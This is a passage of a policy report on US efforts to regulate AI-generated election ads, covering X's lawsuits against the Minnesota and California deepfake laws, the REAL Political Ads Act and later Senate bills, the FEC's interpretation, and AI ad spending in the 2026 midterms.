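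X was still testing these labels a week after the midterms. They would give viewers information similar to what the lawmakers wanted without relying on the poster's honesty, though false positives are a risk. O'Herlihy's examples were for posts, and X has not announced a similar requirement for political advertisers.

### The lawsuits against state deepfake laws

While X was developing its own measures, it was also in court challenging two state laws on election deepfakes. Both go further than the disclosure Klobuchar and Clarke had asked about. Minnesota's law punishes people for spreading certain deepfakes, and California's would have made platforms block them.

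Minnesota's law applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and once absentee voting has begun. According to FindLaw, the maximum penalty for a first offence is 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. A repeat offence within five years can bring five years in prison. X sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in 2025. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, is too vague, and conflicts with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. TechStory reported that X also pointed to Community Notes as an adequate safeguard.

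The court has not yet decided whether X is right. It first paused X's constitutional claims during an appeal in another challenge to the law, Kohls v. Ellison, but let the Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino denied X's request for an early ruling in its favour. She found that X had not shown that the law could harm it, which a plaintiff must do to have standing to sue (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). The more firmly X holds that users are responsible for what they post, the harder it is for X to show that Minnesota might prosecute it.

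In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the law in the Kohls case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). X has since amended its complaint. In September 2026 Ellison asked the judge to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

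X has had more success in court against California's AB 2655. The law would have required large platforms themselves to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025, ruling that Section 230 overrode it. California appealed, and in March 2026 X and the other challengers were asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold his ruling, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

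## The REAL Political Ads Act and the attempts to make disclosure law

X's lawsuits are about state laws that punish or block deepfakes. The federal bill that Klobuchar and Clarke were promoting when they wrote to Meta and X was milder. It would have required a disclaimer on any campaign ad with AI-generated images, but would not otherwise have restricted how campaigns used AI.

That bill was the REAL Political Ads Act of May 2023, H.R. 3044 in the House and S. 1596 in the Senate. "REAL" stands for "Require the Exposure of AI-Led". AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the House text in its *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023). That text differs only in minor wording from the U.S. Senate's *REAL Political Advertisements Act*.

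### What the bill would have required

The bill adds to the section of the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 that requires advertisers to state who paid for an ad. That section covers public advertising by political committees, which include parties and federal candidates' campaigns. It also covers ads by anyone else that urge people to elect or defeat a federal candidate, ask for contributions, or count as "electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election.

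The bill would have added paid online ads to the electioneering category if they ran on a website, app, ad network or search engine with at least 50 million US visitors a month. It would still have excluded unpaid posts. It would also have excluded ads about candidates for governor, mayor or other state and local offices, because the 1971 act deals with federal elections. The bill did not cover issue ads in general. Its definitions mention ads about national legislative issues only to identify which platforms it covers.

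An ad needed a disclaimer if it contained an image or video footage that generative AI had produced "in whole or in part". The requirement applied whether or not the material looked realistic, showed a real person or could mislead anyone.

The disclaimer had to state clearly and conspicuously that the ad contained such an image or footage. The bill left further requirements for the statement's contents to the FEC, but described formats that would automatically count as clear and conspicuous:

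- in a text or graphic ad, letters at least as large as most of the ad's text, in a separate box with reasonable colour contrast;
- in a video with sound, a statement at the beginning or end, both in writing for at least four seconds and aloud for at least three.

An advertiser could choose another format but would then risk a dispute over whether it was clear enough.

The FEC would have had 120 days after enactment to issue a regulation defining AI-generated content and explaining how to tell whether an ad contained it. It would also have had to report to Congress on compliance within two years. The disclosure requirement would have applied to ads from 1 January 2024 whether or not the regulation was ready, so campaigns might have had to comply without a definition of AI-generated content.

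The bill sets no penalty of its own. A missing disclaimer would have fallen under the 1971 act's general enforcement rules, which allow a civil penalty of up to a fixed sum or the amount involved in the violation, whichever is greater. The limits are higher for knowing and wilful violations.

Klobuchar and Clarke addressed their questions to the platforms, but their bill would have required only advertisers to disclose the use of AI. Meta and X would have had no new duty to ask about AI, show a label or reject an ad that lacked the disclaimer.

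### Three ads under the bill and Meta's rule

Suppose advertisers make the three ads below with AI tools from a company other than Meta, then pay to run them on Facebook during a federal campaign.

| Ad | REAL Political Ads Act | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The Republican National Committee's April 2023 video of invented crises | Disclaimer in the ad | Disclosure to Meta, because the scenes look real but never happened |
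| A candidate's cloned voice over a screen of plain text | Nothing, because the trigger leaves out sound | Disclosure to Meta |
| A real candidate speaking in front of an AI-made skyline | Disclaimer in the ad | No disclosure, if the skyline makes no difference to the ad's claim |

The small, faint disclaimer in the Republican committee's video would not have met the bill's standard format, which also required a spoken statement. Viewers would have seen and heard a disclaimer in that format without doing anything, but when Meta's rule began, they had to click on an ad to see the company's label.

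The bill's most serious gap is its treatment of cloned voices. It includes a format for disclaimers on audio ads, but only AI-generated images or footage trigger the duty to include one, so the duty never applies to an ad with only sound. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden told people not to vote. The bill would not have required a disclaimer on that call even if a campaign had paid for it. If a campaign had dubbed a cloned voice onto genuine footage, the FEC would have had to decide whether AI had generated the footage "in part".

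The bill requires too much of an ad in which only the skyline is AI-generated. The spoken statement alone would take up a fifth of a 15-second ad, and viewers might conclude that the candidate was fake as well. The FEC could have tried to exempt trivial uses, but the bill's phrase "in whole or in part" left it little room to do so.

The bill would have applied to the same ads on television and on X, where Meta's rule does not apply. But Meta's rule covers state and local candidates and social issues, which the bill mostly left out. Meta can also change its rule at any time, as it did in 2026, while changing a statute would take another act of Congress.

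### The free speech objections and two later bills

The Senate bill had four sponsors, all Democrats. It went to the Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, and LegiScan's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023) lists no further action. The House bill also stalled in committee, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Klobuchar put more effort into two later bills with Republican sponsors. In September 2023 she introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770) with Josh Hawley of Missouri and others. According to her office's *Klobuchar, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines for Election Offices*, the bill would ban using AI to make materially deceptive content that falsely depicts federal candidates to influence an election. It would exempt parody, satire and news reporting, and let the candidates depicted sue.

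The other bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875), which Klobuchar sponsored with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, was closer to the REAL Political Ads Act. It required disclaimers only on political ads "substantially generated by AI".

Critics had raised the main objection to such laws before either bill reached a vote. In a statement TechFreedom published the day before Klobuchar's September 2023 hearing, its attorney Ari Cohn, who testified at the hearing, argued that political speech has the highest level of First Amendment protection and that using AI does not change this. His written testimony, *AI and the Future of our Elections* (Cohn, 2023), begins with the constitutional protection for false speech and then discusses false speech about elections.

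This argument is strongest against a ban. A disclaimer law leaves the ad's message in place, and Klobuchar later told the Senate that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. The Court did so in *Citizens United* (2010), for example, while striking down limits on corporate political spending. But the rules in that case concerned who paid for political messages. Making a campaign disclose how it produced a picture is harder to justify, especially if the picture deceives no one.

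The Murkowski bill partly addressed this objection. Klobuchar said that she and Murkowski had used feedback from a committee hearing to make clear that minor uses of AI, such as cropping, colour editing and cosmetic adjustments, would not count. Google's and Meta's own rules already had similar exemptions. The AI-made skyline might not need a disclaimer under this version, depending on how much of an ad must be AI-made to qualify as "substantially" generated by AI.

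On 15 May 2024 the Rules Committee approved both the ban and the disclaimer bill by 9 votes to 2, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2024), which called the votes bipartisan. But Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that the panel's Republicans supported only a third bill, which would create voluntary guidelines for election officials. The ban and the disclaimer bill had Republican sponsors, so both descriptions are understandable, but the votes gave little sign that either bill could overcome opposition from the committee's Republicans.

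The conservative group Americans for Prosperity also objected. In *Testimony*, written on the group's behalf on the day of the vote, Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024) expressed "deep concerns" about all three bills.

On 31 July 2024 Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the ban and the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, blocked both. She argued that the ban was too broad, that it would prohibit political ads made with commonly used editing programs, and that its vague terms would discourage protected speech (Congressional Record, 2024). Klobuchar replied that lawyers from both parties had drafted the bill narrowly so that it could survive in court. She added that Hawley would not have backed anything radical, but did not address the objection about editing programs.

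Klobuchar argued for the disclaimer bill partly by citing a video that Elon Musk had posted the previous weekend, which imitated Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. She said the ban would not cover the video because it was a parody, but someone who heard only a few sentences might believe that Harris was speaking. A disclaimer would address that risk without suppressing the parody.

Fischer's objection to this second bill had little to do with AI. She said it echoed the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, which had failed because they placed new federal burdens on speech. She argued that adding a definition of AI to "these partisan bills" did not solve the problem. "Partisan" is a poor description of the Honest Ads Act, which Klobuchar had reintroduced in 2023 with Lindsey Graham, a Republican. But Fischer's complaint about wider regulation also applies to the REAL Political Ads Act, which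 would have expanded the definition of electioneering communications and brought more online ads under campaign finance law, even if they contained no AI.

Klobuchar hoped that she and Fischer could at least agree on disclaimers in the autumn, but neither bill became law.

### The FEC's answer and Senator Schiff's bills

In 2023, Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a rule making clear that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covered deceptive AI in campaign ads. According to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, senators at Klobuchar's hearing also discussed giving the FEC power to protect elections against fraudulent AI-generated messages.

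In September 2024 the FEC issued an interpretation instead of a new rule, stating that the ban applies whatever technology someone uses. This gave Public Citizen part of what it wanted, but it did not require anyone to disclose the use of AI or add a disclaimer. The ban is also narrow. It bars candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak or act for an opposing candidate or party in a damaging way, and bars anyone from raising money under such a claim. A campaign that puts its own name on an ad showing a fake opponent can argue that it has not pretended to be anyone else.

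In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed changes to the same part of the law. His AI Ads Act, which he first introduced in 2024 as a member of the House, would extend the ban on impersonating candidates to AI-generated content and tighten the restrictions on damaging fraud, according to Tani (2026), in *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*. His other bill would require labels on some influencers' posts that political committees had paid for. Neither bill would require the general AI disclaimer that Klobuchar and Clarke had proposed.

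Tani doubted that such laws would keep up with the technology. He wrote that AI may soon be so common in ordinary creative software that separating human work from AI work becomes difficult or almost pointless. This would be a particular problem for the REAL Political Ads Act, which would have required disclosure if AI was used for even part of one image. It would matter less for a law based on whether an ad misrepresents a candidate.

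### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

In June 2026, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reported that Democrats wanted to require disclosure of AI use if they retook Congress. By then, campaigns were spending far more on AI-made ads than in 2024.

The most detailed count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. It had found 33 AI-made ads by May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that the count had reached 220 ads and more than $137 million by 11 October. The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns.

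Two press reports in October made the increase look more sudden than it was. On 6 October, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) gave essentially the September figures. Ten days later, The New York Times reported the larger total. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), the Times also found that AI had let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Republican campaigns and allied groups were behind more than 80% of the ads.

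After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final total of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter. Even that was less than 2% of the more than $10 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising.

The Wesleyan team found AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having its staff look for signs of AI. It then used AdImpact's estimates of what each ad cost. The team calls the result an undercount because these methods would miss AI that no one noticed or reported.

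In September, 69% of the ads had no AI disclaimer, and these accounted for 78% of the spending. By October, more than 70% had none. The true share is probably higher, because ads with a disclaimer are much easier to find. But the count includes harmless uses, such as an AI-made handshake in place of stock footage, so a missing disclaimer does not always mean the ad misled anyone.

Most campaigns in the sample did not volunteer to viewers, in the ad itself, that they had used AI. The figures do not show how many advertisers broke Meta's rule, because the count includes television as well as online ads, and an advertiser could disclose AI use to Meta without putting a disclaimer in the ad.

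A disclaimer may also do little to weaken an attack. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad that showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, found that the ad quoted Talarico's real statements but put them in an invented scene. After 20 seconds, a notice at the bottom of the screen said that AI had generated some of the video. Talarico still accused Paxton's side of lying about him. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, warned that false claims in such ads may influence even voters who recognise the AI.

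### State laws and the Blakeman ad

States have gone further than Congress. Klobuchar told the Senate in July 2024 that 18 states had passed laws on AI in elections, including eight that required disclaimers on AI-generated political ads. By 2026 at least 29 states had banned or restricted AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, which cited the National Conference of State Legislatures. The laws differ, so a campaign may need a disclaimer in only some states.

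New York requires political ads to disclose their use of AI, but Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that an ad in that year's race for governor never mentioned it. The 43-second ad, released by the Republican candidate, Bruce Blakeman, shows AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walking through a park and having a conversation that makes both look bad. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint with the Board of Elections in August about Blakeman's use of AI in his ads. His campaign did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

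The REAL Political Ads Act would not have applied to this ad, because it did not cover races for governor. The ad shows that a campaign can fail to meet a legal duty, at least until someone complains and a regulator acts, but it can't show how often campaigns ignore state laws. Blakeman's campaign did include the older kind of disclaimer, with small text throughout the ad stating who had paid for it.
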